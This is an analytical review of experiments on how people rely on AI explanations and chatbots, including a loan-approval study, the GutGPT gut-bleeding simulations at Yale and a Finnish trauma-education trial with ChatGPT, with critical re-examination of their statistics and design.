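The loan study by He and colleagues was much larger and measured what people did with a prediction. Its 306 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged ten loan applications that listed 11 facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history. For each application, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right about seven and wrong about three.

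Participants were in five groups of 61 or 62 people, which differed in how they could explore the prediction:

- The control group saw the prediction with no explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis.
- The scripted chatbot group had the same explanations, but reached them by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
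- The steered chatbot group had a similar script that also prompted them to compare the explanations with the three facts they had relied on most.
- The GPT-4 group could type any question. GPT-4 chose an explanation method, received its results and wrote a reply.

Only the GPT-4 group used a language model. Unlike the Explainability Assistant, its chatbot generated the wording of its explanations. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up after registering their plans for the other four. Its results are therefore more exploratory, and differences between its participants and those in the other groups could have affected them.

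In the loan study, the chatbots were slower than the dashboard. Sessions averaged 22 minutes for the control group, 34 for the dashboard group, 52 for the scripted chatbot, 45 for the steered one and 62 for GPT-4. With TalkToModel, people had a specific question and could stop as soon as they found the answer. The loan study had no such stopping point, and chatbot users had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each application. The GPT-4 group asked 1,946 questions, about three per application.

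The extra time did not noticeably improve their understanding. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots. He and colleagues also compared the three facts each person considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking. On this measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than every other group that had explanations. This test is imperfect because a person may know what the model relied on and still base their own decision on something else.

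Participants also did not trust the chatbots significantly more than the dashboard. According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface can improve both understanding and trust. However, the differences in the paper's results are small and could be due to chance. If anything, the GPT-4 group's trust ratings were slightly lower than those of the other groups given explanations.

People's decisions showed a clearer effect:

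| Group | Final decisions correct | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 90% | 87% | 23% |
| Steered chatbot | 64% | 85% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 87% | 93% | 11% |

The first and last columns are from He et al. The two middle columns are calculated from their averages for accuracy and agreement, which is possible because each decision had only two possible answers and exactly seven of the model's ten predictions were right. Rounding could shift the figures for wrong advice by up to two points.

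Every form of explanation made people follow more of the AI's correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice, so total accuracy hardly changed and the differences were not significant. No group reached 70%, the accuracy people would have had if they had copied the AI every time.

As in the study of dermatologists, the figures for wrong advice followed include mistakes that people had already made on their own. The last column leaves these out. People in the control group kept a correct first answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with GPT-4. Both drops were statistically significant, but the two scripted chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard. This suggests that the chat format alone had little effect, and that the harm came from something specific to the GPT-4 version. However, the measure is coarse because each person's score is based on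 at most three applications.

He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. A fluent reply could well strengthen this illusion. People who found the explanations more useful tended to keep a correct answer less often (correlation −0.30). The correlation for trust was weaker (−0.20). These figures fit the idea, but they could also mean that people inclined to follow the AI rated it higher.

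Another possibility is that people treated GPT-4 as a second adviser. Some asked it whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, a question they could not ask a dashboard. If GPT-4 repeated the prediction in its own words, people may have mistaken this for independent support. The experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to check by analysing what people did after asking such questions.

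It is unclear how much of this applies to clinicians. Most of the participants had no special knowledge of lending, and in a pilot study people working without help judged only about 60% of the applications correctly. A doctor has more grounds for disagreeing with a prediction and more to lose by accepting a bad one. GPT-4 is also several generations behind current language models. A better language model might explain the predictions more accurately, but they would still be wrong in the same three cases.

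### Finding an answer and judging it

People using TalkToModel found answers in half the time, while people using the GPT-4 chatbot gave up more of their correct decisions. Both can be true because the tasks were different. The software already contains the information a person needs to find out what a model predicts and why, but they usually need outside evidence to judge whether the prediction is right.

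Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot why the invented patient's risk is 26%, and it replies within seconds that the main reason is her low haemoglobin. This is correct about the model. But she may have had the same low haemoglobin for years because of kidney disease, and the model may not take old results into account. Her true risk could then be much lower. The doctor will discover this only by looking up her earlier blood tests, which no explanation of the score will include. The chatbot has saved the doctor a minute that could be spent on those tests or on the next patient.

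*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted a simulated AI's decision about a meal's fat content. In another, people made the decision themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw its explanations. The explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

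People predicted the AI's decisions correctly 64% of the time, whether it explained them with similar meals or with ingredient lists. When they had to make their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredient lists, yet they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Researchers who tested only how well people could predict the AI would have missed this difference, and those who relied on a questionnaire would have favoured the worse explanation. The questions in the TalkToModel and Tartu studies resemble the prediction task, so their results are weak evidence of how clinicians would handle a wrong prediction.

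Easier access can increase over-reliance even if doctors are no more inclined to follow bad advice. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and doctors follow every one they find. If they find 60% of each kind on a dashboard, they follow 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones. If they find 90% of each kind through a chatbot, they follow 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The over-reliance rate (the share of wrong recommendations followed) rises from 60% to 90%, while the under-reliance rate (the share of right ones not followed) falls from 40% to 10%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

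This cannot explain the loan study, where everyone saw every prediction. There, the explanations themselves seem to have made people more willing to accept the predictions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person check the answer. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that influenced a prediction allows no such check, because it shows how the model reached its answer but not whether the answer is true.

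To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not let people check the answer, only three showed this gain, and in those three people and AI did as well without the explanation. The sepsis study in which doctors negotiated with an AI's recommendations is among the 21 that showed no gain. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results had appeared, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

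On this view, explaining a model through conversation can work as long as the reply contains something the user can check. Two of the five successful experiments used interactive explanations in words, for multiple-choice questions. If a chatbot quotes the guideline passage that recommends an endoscopy within 24 hours, the doctor can read it and see whether it applies to the patient. If the chatbot only says that low haemoglobin raised the score, the doctor learns something about the model but still cannot tell whether this patient will need a transfusion.

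A chatbot lets a doubtful user ask again, which could in principle expose a mistake. However, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which planted errors in a chatbot's replies, found that this was often not enough. Users who relied too heavily on the chatbot sometimes hesitated over a reply and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the wrong answer. Follow-up questions are a poor check if the answers come from the same faulty source.

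*Show Me How* (2025) combined a chatbot with counterfactual explanations for non-experts. Participants who knew about the failings of language models were more cautious with the chatbot's replies. Novices seemed readier to accept them, although the study did not measure over-reliance directly. The paper recommends warning users about invented facts through tutorials or notices in the software. Such a warning might make a doctor more careful in general, but the doctor would still not know which replies were wrong.

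## The Yale simulations: a chatbot added to a dashboard for bleeding patients

A Yale team tested its chatbot, GutGPT, in conditions much closer to a hospital's than the tests of TalkToModel and the Explainability Assistant, where participants had no patient to treat and no colleagues to consult. Small groups of junior doctors or medical students treated a mannequin simulating a patient with bleeding from the gut. Some groups had only a dashboard, and the others had the same dashboard plus GutGPT.

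Three interim publications describe this trial. Chan and colleagues reported survey results for 55 participants in December 2023, and a conference abstract, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding on Clinician Trust* (2024), summarised the same interim sample. In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues examined 31 participants more closely, especially what they typed and said in interviews. This paper came out after Chan and colleagues' report but covers fewer people, so it probably reflects an earlier stage of recruitment. Because the samples overlap, agreement between the publications does not count as replication.

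The Yale group published its final report in August 2025. All the trial results below come from the interim publications, and the final figures may differ.

### What the risk model can rule out

GutGPT's risk estimates come from a separate predictive model. Shung, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, trained such a model on 2,546 patients who came to two emergency departments with visible bleeding, and tested it on 926 patients at another hospital. It needs only information recorded electronically within four hours of arrival. The version in GutGPT is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses some patients to choose its yes-or-no tests and others to estimate risk, which makes the estimates less likely to reflect quirks of one group.

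American guidelines recommend identifying patients whose risk is so low that they can go home. The cut-off for "very low risk" is the score at which the model's sensitivity is 99%, meaning it identifies 99% of the patients who will need treatment or die within 30 days. Its specificity is the share of the other patients it correctly labels "very low risk". Rajashekar and colleagues report a specificity of 46% in the internal test and 33% at the outside hospital.

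Suppose 1,000 bleeding patients arrive at that outside hospital, and 400 of them will need treatment (counting any deaths in this group).

| | Will need treatment | Will not need treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very low risk": sent home | 4 | 198 | 202 |
| "Not very low risk": kept in | 396 | 402 | 798 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The hospital can send 202 people home, and four of them (2%) will need treatment. It keeps the other 798, about half of whom do not need to stay. A "very low risk" label therefore lowers a patient's estimated chance of needing treatment from 40% to 2%, while a "not very low risk" label raises it only from 40% to about 50%. Doctors should give the reassuring label far more weight than the worrying one. A chatbot could easily obscure this difference by presenting both labels with equal confidence.

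The example also depends on how many of the patients need an intervention. A review, *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding*, cites studies in which that share ranged from 12% to 76%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about one in 240 of the patients sent home would need an intervention if the share were 12%, and one in 11 if it were 76%.

A specificity of 33% is low, but the alternatives are worse. Doctors usually assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for blood results, pulse, blood pressure and a few other facts. Shung and colleagues found that, at 99% sensitivity, their model identified 37.9% of very-low-risk patients and the Glasgow-Blatchford Score identified 18.5%. (The gap between 37.9% and 33% may mean that the team revised the model between papers.) Of the 600 invented patients who needed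 no treatment, doctors would release 227 using the model and 111 using the older score. The Yale team therefore had good reason to want doctors to use its model.

### How GutGPT answers a question

GutGPT used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that is now many generations old. Each time somebody asked a question, the software added the relevant text from guidelines for gut bleeding to the prompt. Rajashekar and colleagues describe GutGPT as trained on these guidelines, but the appendix to Chan and colleagues' paper describes no such training.

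The program loads the patient's record when it starts. After the user types a question, a first call to the language model, with a few worked examples, sorts the question into one of three categories:

- **Predicted risk.** The language model reports the risk model's estimate with the label "very low risk" or "not very low risk". On request, it adds the three characteristics that contributed most.
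- **Guidelines.** The language model answers, with citations, from the best-matching passage of the American College of Gastroenterology's guideline on upper gut bleeding.
- **Anything else.** The language model answers without any retrieved text. Its only special instruction is that it must answer gut-related questions for medical professionals.

If a question spans several categories, a final call combines the answers. Rajashekar and colleagues mention only the risk and guideline categories, so the design may have varied between versions.

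Some of the participants' questions are easy to sort. "What is this pt's risk of in-hospital intervention?" should go to the risk model, and a question about whether to give octreotide and vasopressin together or only one of them should go to the guideline. But "should i admit this patient" could reasonably go to either. Sorting matters because a treatment question placed in the "anything else" category gets an answer that isn't based on a guideline but reads as fluently as the others.

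The dashboard had two tabs. One had sliders for what-if analysis, next to charts comparing the patient with the 100 most similar people in the training data. The other tab explained the model more generally. A user could pick a characteristic, such as haemoglobin, and see how the predicted risk changed with it, either on average or as a separate line for each patient. Neither paper describes any written explanation of the score on the dashboard.

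### Two phases with a mannequin

The simulations took place in a mock examination room with a full-body mannequin and a monitor that displayed its pulse and blood pressure. A gastroenterologist played the patient, answering questions through a speaker in the mannequin. One computer had a practice version of Epic, a widely used electronic record, with the invented patient's laboratory results, medicines and history. Another computer ran either GutGPT or the dashboard.

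The researchers put participants into teams of two to four and randomly assigned each team to an interface. They did this twice, so a team could have the chatbot in one phase and not in the other.

| | Risk phase | Content phase |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Three | Two |
| Task | Discharge the patient, observe or admit | Decide on initial treatment |
| Chatbot group | GutGPT and dashboard, 24 people | GutGPT and dashboard, 28 people |
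| Comparison group | Dashboard, 31 people | Dashboard and online resources, 23 people |
| Main measure | Questionnaire on acceptance and trust | Test of guideline knowledge |

The numbers are those of Chan and colleagues. According to Rajashekar and colleagues, both groups could also use any internet tool in both phases.

Every team in the risk phase had the dashboard, so the trial tests the effect of adding a chatbot to a dashboard. It cannot show how a chatbot would perform alone. GutGPT could also answer from the guideline, which the dashboard group had to search for online, so any advantage may come from easier access to the guideline rather than from the conversation.

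The two random assignments make good use of a small number of participants, but they complicate the content phase. Some comparison teams had used GutGPT shortly before and may have remembered its answers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity from the first phase could lead them to underestimate effects in the second, but they think giving everyone an overview of the systems beforehand reduced the problem.

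The 31 participants in Rajashekar and colleagues' study formed 12 teams. Sixteen were medical students, nine were residents (doctors in specialist training) in emergency medicine and six were residents in internal medicine. Each team came from only one of these groups but included people with different amounts of experience. No fully qualified specialist took part, and about three-quarters of the participants were under 29. They may well have been more comfortable with a chatbot than the doctors who supervise them would be.

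### Did the chatbot make the system easier to use?

Participants completed a questionnaire adapted from UTAUT before and after the risk cases. Effort expectancy (perceived ease of use) rose most in the GutGPT group. Trust and intention to use rose in both groups, though intention to use rose more in the dashboard group. Chan and colleagues did no statistical testing, because the sample was small and the trial was still recruiting. They described the effect on trust and acceptance as mixed and warned that greater ease of use might not lead to more trust or use.

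Rajashekar and colleagues are less cautious. Their abstract says they "find evidence that LLM augmentation improves ease-of-use", and their conclusion states without qualification that it does. Yet they describe their figures as trends that cannot support conclusions about statistical significance. The conference abstract does not single out ease of use, and it concludes that acceptance may improve with or without a language model.

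The sample was far too small for the claim. The researchers had calculated that they needed 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. With 31 and 24 people, a simple comparison has that chance only if the true difference is large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Because teammates influence one another, their answers may also be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference would have to be about a full standard deviation.

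The questionnaire also covered six subjects: trust, intention to use, ease of use, usefulness, the influence of colleagues and the available support. If there were no real differences and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The measures surely overlap, which lowers that figure. Still, one of six averages will usually stand out, and nobody tested whether the difference here was larger than chance would produce.

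A higher effort expectancy score after the simulations may mean that GutGPT was easy to use, but it may also mean that participants had come to understand AI clinical decision support systems (AI-CDSS) better. The example item Chan and colleagues give, "I find AI-CDSS to be clear and understandable", refers to such systems in general. Participants first answered the same questions before using either interface, and they attended a lesson on these systems as well as the simulations before answering again.

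Rajashekar and colleagues also asked people about the system they had just used. They took four favourable statements from the System Usability Scale and scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| The system was easy to use | 0.75 |
| Most people would learn to use it very quickly | 0.70 |
| Its functions were well integrated | 0.55 |
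| I felt confident using it | 0.35 |

These averages combine people who had the chatbot with people who had only the dashboard, so they cannot show which was easier to use. None of the chatbot users disagreed that the system was easy to use or quick to learn, but they were somewhat less likely than dashboard users to feel confident with it. Confidence might matter more than ease in an emergency. On a 0 to 100 scale, the four averages combine to about 65, close to the usual benchmark of 68 for the full questionnaire. The comparison is rough because the full questionnaire also includes unfavourable statements, which help offset some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

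The number of answers is uncertain. The researchers added these statements partway through the trial and report 22 responses. But an average of 0.75 from 22 people would require a total of 16.5, which is impossible when every answer is a whole number. All four averages and their standard deviations fit 20 answers exactly, so two people may have skipped the questions. This hardly changes the result, which is based on few people either way.

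Interviews provide the best evidence that the chatbot was easier to use than the dashboard. Eight participants compared GutGPT with other chatbots, and many said that knowing ChatGPT had made GutGPT easy to use. One resident said, "I immediately knew what to do when I started using it". Five people found the dashboard less intuitive than the chatbot.

GutGPT was therefore probably easier to learn than this particular dashboard. The TalkToModel study supports this, since people there also found answers more easily by typing questions. The Yale trial does not establish how much easier GutGPT was. Intention to use rose more in the dashboard group, but that difference is also untested and should not count as evidence against chatbots.

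The knowledge test has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that GutGPT appeared to improve mastery of the guidelines, but they report in their results that both groups improved. People will probably do better on a second test on the same subject after treating two relevant patients, whichever interface they use.

### Unreadable charts and long answers

Nine participants had trouble interpreting the dashboard's graphs. An emergency medicine resident compared the display to "looking at the engine of a car that you just bought". Others ran out of time to learn how to use it, and many teams ignored it. Rajashekar and colleagues write that most of the 31 participants found the dashboard hard to interpret or not worth the time, although the complaints they count do not clearly add up to a majority.

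This makes the dashboard a weak comparator. A chart of how predicted risk varies with haemoglobin across thousands of patients may help a data scientist check the model, but a doctor with a bleeding patient needs to know whether the patient can go home. GutGPT answered that question in words, and a dashboard with a plain sentence at the top might have answered it too.

Some participants preferred words, but one medical student who had bad past experiences with text-based AI said, "I trust much more when I see the numbers than the words."

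One difficulty with the chatbot was knowing what to type. "We don't really know the right questions to ask it", an emergency medicine resident said, adding that the AI might mislead someone who did not understand it. Choosing questions became easier with practice. Several people suggested adding a list of common questions or autocomplete, as in a search engine.

Seven participants found the answers too long, and three complained of dense paragraphs that were hard to skim. They wanted bullet points or the main steps highlighted. One emergency resident liked the response but would read one during a shift only for patients who raised some doubt. That seems a sensible way to use a slow tool, but the chatbot then cannot help when a doctor is confident about a patient and wrong.

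Some participants wasted considerable time typing in laboratory results and vital signs because they didn't realize GutGPT had already loaded them automatically. Five participants were unhappy with how the chatbot connected to the record. A dashboard shows the patient's values next to the sliders, but an empty text box doesn't show which data the chatbot already has.

The Glasgow-Blatchford Score caused another misunderstanding. Several participants asked GutGPT to calculate it, as they normally would with an online calculator. GutGPT had no calculator, so it either replied that it could not compute the score or listed the components. One internal medicine resident concluded that using the website was easier. The score identifies about half as many very-low-risk patients as the model already on the participants' screen, but they knew the score and probably knew how to defend it to a supervisor.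 The developers could have answered the request by providing both the score and the model's result and explaining the difference.

### Three questions of thirteen words

Teams typically asked GutGPT one to five questions per case, with an average of about three questions and 13 words per question. Medical students and residents asked similar numbers of questions, of similar length. Rajashekar and colleagues offer these figures as a baseline for how teams use a chatbot under time pressure.

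Teams asked an average of 2.4 questions in the risk cases and 3.9 in the content cases. This may be because treatment involves more decisions than admission, or because the content cases always came second, when participants knew the chatbot better. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about question length. In one passage, questions are longer in the content cases (15.3 words against 11.0), but in another there is an explanation of why they were shorter.

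Within the risk phase, teams asked many more questions about a borderline patient, whose results could justify either admission or discharge, than about the other two. The researchers had put the cases in random order, so growing familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference. Teams seem to have turned to the chatbot when they were unsure, which fits what they said in interviews.

The questions varied widely. One team asked for the patient's age, which was in the record. Another gave a full history and asked GutGPT to write a specialist's consultation note. A third wrote that the laboratory results were normal and that they thought the patient should go home, then asked, "do you agree?" That wording encourages agreement, so if GutGPT said yes, the team might feel they had a second opinion even though they had supplied it themselves.

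More recent work suggests that clinicians also ask brief, factual questions when they use tools other than GutGPT and models other than GPT-3.5. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases alone with language-model tools. Six were attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors responsible for patients. In 86% of the encounters, clinicians used the language model to look up facts such as a dose or a guideline. One called it "basically like UpToDate but faster", UpToDate being a popular medical reference site. They skimmed the answer in 70% of encounters and often stopped once they found the number or drug they wanted.

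Those percentages are approximate because AI agents classified the transcripts alongside a researcher, and the agents often disagreed about whether a clinician had skimmed or read in full. But the behaviour fits the Yale complaints about long answers. It also limits how much a better language model can help, since a doctor who stops reading after the first paragraph won't see careful reasoning in the fourth.

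How clinicians write their questions may affect how deeply they engage with the answers. Rahdari and colleagues asked five of the clinicians to write a note to a specialist, as they would in ordinary work, and give it to the language model. These clinicians engaged more deeply with the answers than the seven who had used the model as they liked. The groups were tiny, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. Still, this approach uses a skill doctors already have from writing referrals, and most have never learned to write prompts.

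### Citations and trust

The most common reason participants gave for not trusting GutGPT was that they did not know where its information came from. Only some of its answers had citations. Participants said those answers were especially useful, and one asked for links to the sources. Others worried about invented facts, or about who would be liable if they followed the advice and the patient was harmed. One pointed out that GutGPT lacked the atmospheric and emotional information that a doctor picks up when entering a patient's room.

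Rajashekar and colleagues conclude from these interviews that answers with citations improve trust, and they recommend including relevant citations in every response. Their trial could not test this effect because it did not vary the citations.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 members of the public to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate how far they trusted each answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Among those shown citations, some saw relevant links and others saw links taken at random from questions other people had asked earlier.

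Citations raised participants' trust in the answers, and one citation raised it as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. They checked the citations on only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. They had less trust in the answers they checked, either because they checked when they were already suspicious or because of what they found.

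Doctors should be harder to mislead about medicine than the public is about arbitrary questions. A citation to a named guideline also lets them verify the answer, and Fok and Weld expect this kind of explanation to improve decisions. But doctors have to open the guideline for this to work. Yale participants who found the answers too long to read in an emergency may not have had time to read the guideline either. If citations make doctors trust answers more without checking them, doctors will be more likely to follow wrong answers as well as right ones.

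A missing citation in GutGPT may even have been useful, because it could warn the doctor that an answer about treatment did not come from the guideline. In the design that Chan and colleagues describe, answers in the guideline category have citations, while those in the "anything else" category have no retrieved source to cite. Developers who want a citation on every answer would first need to make sure that every answer has a real source, or doctors would still receive unsourced answers but without the warning.

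The trial's reports also do not show whether participants were right to distrust GutGPT, because they give no figures for the accuracy of its answers during the simulations. In later, separate work, much of the same group (Giuffrè, You and colleagues) developed a method called EVAL for grading language models' answers about upper gut bleeding, and applied it to GPT-3.5 and several newer models.

### Seniority and the keyboard

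Rajashekar and colleagues assigned the most senior member of each team to operate the dashboard or GutGPT, while the others questioned and examined the mannequin and collected information from the record. They wanted to copy the way real teams divide their work. They conclude that senior members engaged more with the system, but this finding partly reflects the assigned roles.

The junior members' comments show what this arrangement was like for the rest of the team. One internal medicine resident said, "I let [the senior team member] deal with the model", and concentrated on the history and the examination. Another got only a brief look at an answer that seemed useful. So one person often examined the patient while another read GutGPT's advice, and the team would discover any conflict between the advice and the bedside findings only by talking.

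Medical students and residents also described the chatbot differently. Nine students and two residents said that it was very helpful or provided expertise. The study included almost equal numbers of students and residents, but the paper does not report how many in each group had used the chatbot. Some students called GutGPT a "consultant" or an "attending", roles senior to their own. Residents were more likely to call it a "partner" or "team member" that assisted with the decision.

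One student reported adopting GutGPT's suggestions even when they conflicted with the student's own judgement. By contrast, half of the residents who led a team said its recommendations had not affected their decisions. Given the group sizes, there were only five to seven teams of residents, so "half" is probably about three people. These residents may also have been influenced without realising it, or been reluctant to admit that they had followed a chatbot.

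Rajashekar and colleagues interpret the pattern as students deferring to GutGPT and residents using it to confirm what they already thought. This is plausible, since people who know less have more reason to accept help. Deferring may be the right choice if GutGPT is correct more often than the student, while a resident who only looks for confirmation may miss a useful objection. The researchers would have to compare the advice, the decision and the correct answer in each case to judge either habit. The interim publications do not report how often teams discharged or admitted the right patients, and they do not mention any deliberately wrong advice, so they provide no measure of over-reliance or under-reliance.

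Hierarchy also affected whether people expected to use such a system. One student would be more likely to use it "if my attending wanted me to". A resident thought that typing took attention away from the patient, and would use the chatbot only in a team, where somebody else could stay at the bedside. Another student would feel strange using it in an emergency. These are people's predictions of their own behaviour, from interviews of five to ten minutes, but they suggest that a hospital's senior doctors could determine whether staff use a chatbot, regardless of how good its interface is.

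### The design principles

Rajashekar and colleagues draw three principles from the trial:

- **Comprehensive usability.** Developers should improve both the display of the model's output and the chatbot, tell users what they can ask, and connect everything closely to the electronic record.
- **Customised deployment.** Hospitals should adapt the system to users' specialties, experience and roles.
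- **Team dynamics.** Designers should allow for differences in who is on the team and what colleagues think of the system, and provide training where necessary.

The usability principle has the most support. Participants did not know what to type, could not read the graphs and entered data that the software already had. The researchers plan to offer suggested questions and ready-made phrases that clinicians can click to build a query. These would address at least the first problem and make the chatbot more like a dashboard with buttons.

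Their plan for customisation is riskier. They suggest giving less experienced users longer explanations and more references, and giving brief answers to senior users who only want to check a fact or decision. This matches what people asked for, but the students were already the more deferential group, and longer answers with more citations could make them defer more. Students might learn more if they committed to a decision before seeing GutGPT's advice. The residents might benefit from an answer that begins with the best reason against their plan, because a brief confirmation would give them nothing to reconsider.

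The team principle has the least evidence. The software recorded each team's questions together, so the researchers could not tell which member had suggested them. They also did not analyse what teammates said to each other during the cases. Interviews can show that a junior doctor left the chatbot to a senior colleague, but not whether the colleague read the answer aloud, whether anyone challenged it, or whether the team talked less because one member was typing.

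## Emergency simulations: what happened to team discussion and workload

The Yale interviews did not establish whether a team talks less when it has a chatbot to consult. The closest evidence is from a small Finnish trial, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026). Instructors rated the teamwork of student teams during simulated injuries, and some of the teams were given ChatGPT. Those teams seemed to talk less and mostly got lower ratings, but the trial had only eight teams.

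### Eight student teams and eighteen scenarios

The 41 participants were final-year students from the University of Turku taking a voluntary trauma course. They had formed teams of four to six at the start of the academic year. The researchers kept these teams together and randomly assigned four of them (22 students) to have access to ChatGPT and four (19 students) to work without it.

All the teams went through the same 18 scenarios in the same order. Each scenario began with a short introductory video. The students then treated a mannequin or a simpler model while a facilitator asked them questions. For a collapsed lung, they read a simulated X-ray, explained how to place a chest tube and then put one into a cardboard model. Other scenarios were more like an oral exam, with tasks such as naming the compartments of the lower leg. The facilitator recorded the team's answer and response time,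 and gave feedback after each case.

The chatbot teams had a laptop with the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even then. Nobody taught them how to use it, because the researchers wanted to see what students would do without guidance. The teams mostly typed short, broad factual questions, always in Finnish.

| Measure | Without chatbot | With ChatGPT | Reported P |
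|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork rating of each team (1 to 5) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | .08 |
| Correct answers, all teams | 67 of 72 (93%) | 60 of 72 (83%) | .06 |
| Scenarios with the faster median time | 10 of 18 | 8 of 18 | .88 (mean time) |
| Gain in confidence | Larger | Smaller | .02 |
| Quiz four weeks later | 89.2% | 84.4% | .33 |

The totals for correct answers are sums of the published results for each scenario. Confidence in managing trauma rose in both groups. The later quiz had seven questions, and 34 of the 41 students took it. Facilitators had discussed every case with both groups, which may have evened out any difference in what the groups learned.

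All four chatbot teams got the same three scenarios wrong. In those scenarios, three of the four teams without a chatbot correctly described how surgeons fix a broken shinbone with a nail inside the bone, two correctly ranked the common complications of that operation, and all four correctly said when a patient with a chest drain needs surgery to open the chest. In another scenario, all four chatbot teams correctly listed the contents of each compartment of the lower leg, compared with two of the other teams. Every team got the remaining 14 scenarios right.

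Four separate teams therefore made the same three mistakes and no others. This pattern would be expected if they had all copied from the same faulty source. The researchers noticed factual errors in ChatGPT's Finnish replies but kept no record of the questions or replies, so nobody can check whether ChatGPT supplied the wrong answers.

The two questions about the shinbone operation also matter little in the first minutes after an injury. The chest question is more worrying because a patient who needs chest surgery may die without it.

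### Reading instead of talking

The facilitators' notes suggest why the chatbot teams got lower ratings. In several scenarios, students turned to the laptop or silently read ChatGPT's reply instead of discussing the case. They often left the decision to ChatGPT with little discussion or checking. Teams without a chatbot talked through the cases more actively.

ChatGPT replied quickly, though often in general terms, and reading its answer took about as long as the discussion it replaced. This would explain why the chatbot teams were no slower overall. A trial that measured only time would not have detected this shift from discussion to reading.

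Suppose five students are treating a patient with a broken pelvis, and one notices that the blood pressure is falling. She will probably mention it if the team is talking and somebody suggests a scan, but she has less chance to bring it up if everyone is waiting for ChatGPT's reply on a laptop. ChatGPT can't flag the drop either, because nobody has typed in the new blood pressure.

The trial did not test whether losing this kind of exchange caused the wrong answers. The rating scale gave points for turn-taking, shared decisions and contributions from several members, so a team that read in silence would lose points however well it reasoned. Who uses the computer may also matter. In the Yale teams, the most senior member used it while the others examined the patient, but Gustafsson and colleagues do not mention dividing the work this way.

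On a five-point scale, the students' median rating was 2 for whether ChatGPT was simple and intuitive to use and 4 for whether they had encountered inaccuracies or limitations. Its interface is very simple, so the low score for ease of use probably reflects the difficulty of getting a useful answer in the middle of a case. The median was still 4 for whether medical education should include language models.

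### How little eight teams can establish

A simple count shows how easily chance could have produced the teamwork result. If ChatGPT had no effect, the eight teams would have received the same ratings whichever four had the laptop. The number of ways to choose four teams out of eight is:

8! ÷ (4! × 4!) = 70

The eight ratings were five 5s, one 4 and two 3s. The chatbot group had all three ratings below 5 and one 5. There are 70 ways to assign the ratings to two groups of four, and 5 of them give this result, because any of the five 5s could be the one in the chatbot group. Another 5 put the three lower ratings in the other group, an equally large difference in the opposite direction. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this wide in 10 of 70 assignments (P = .14).

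The published figure of .08 matches the result of a type of t test, which assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. These ratings clearly do not, since five of the eight teams got the top mark.

Every chatbot team got 15 of 18 scenarios right. The published effect size for accuracy implies that one of the other teams also got 15 and the remaining three did better. The same count again gives P = .14 instead of the reported .06.

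With only eight teams, even the most extreme result would have been modest evidence. If every team without a chatbot had outscored every team with one, an exact rank test would have given a P of 2 ÷ 70, or .029. If one chatbot team had outscored only the lowest-ranked team in the other group, P would have been 4 ÷ 70, or .057, which misses the usual .05 threshold. The reported P of .02 for confidence is lower than this test can produce, so it must come from another method, perhaps one that counted the students separately even though teammates had shared every case.

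The researchers did not choose a main outcome in advance, and they registered the study on the last day of data collection. Because they had several outcomes to choose from, a low P value for one of them is weaker evidence. The average teamwork rating was 1.25 points lower with ChatGPT, which would be a serious loss if it were real, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

The ratings had problems that adding more teams would not solve. The facilitators could see which teams had a laptop and may have expected it to be disruptive. They used a simple, unvalidated scale made for the course. All four teams without a chatbot got the maximum score, so the scale could not distinguish between them.

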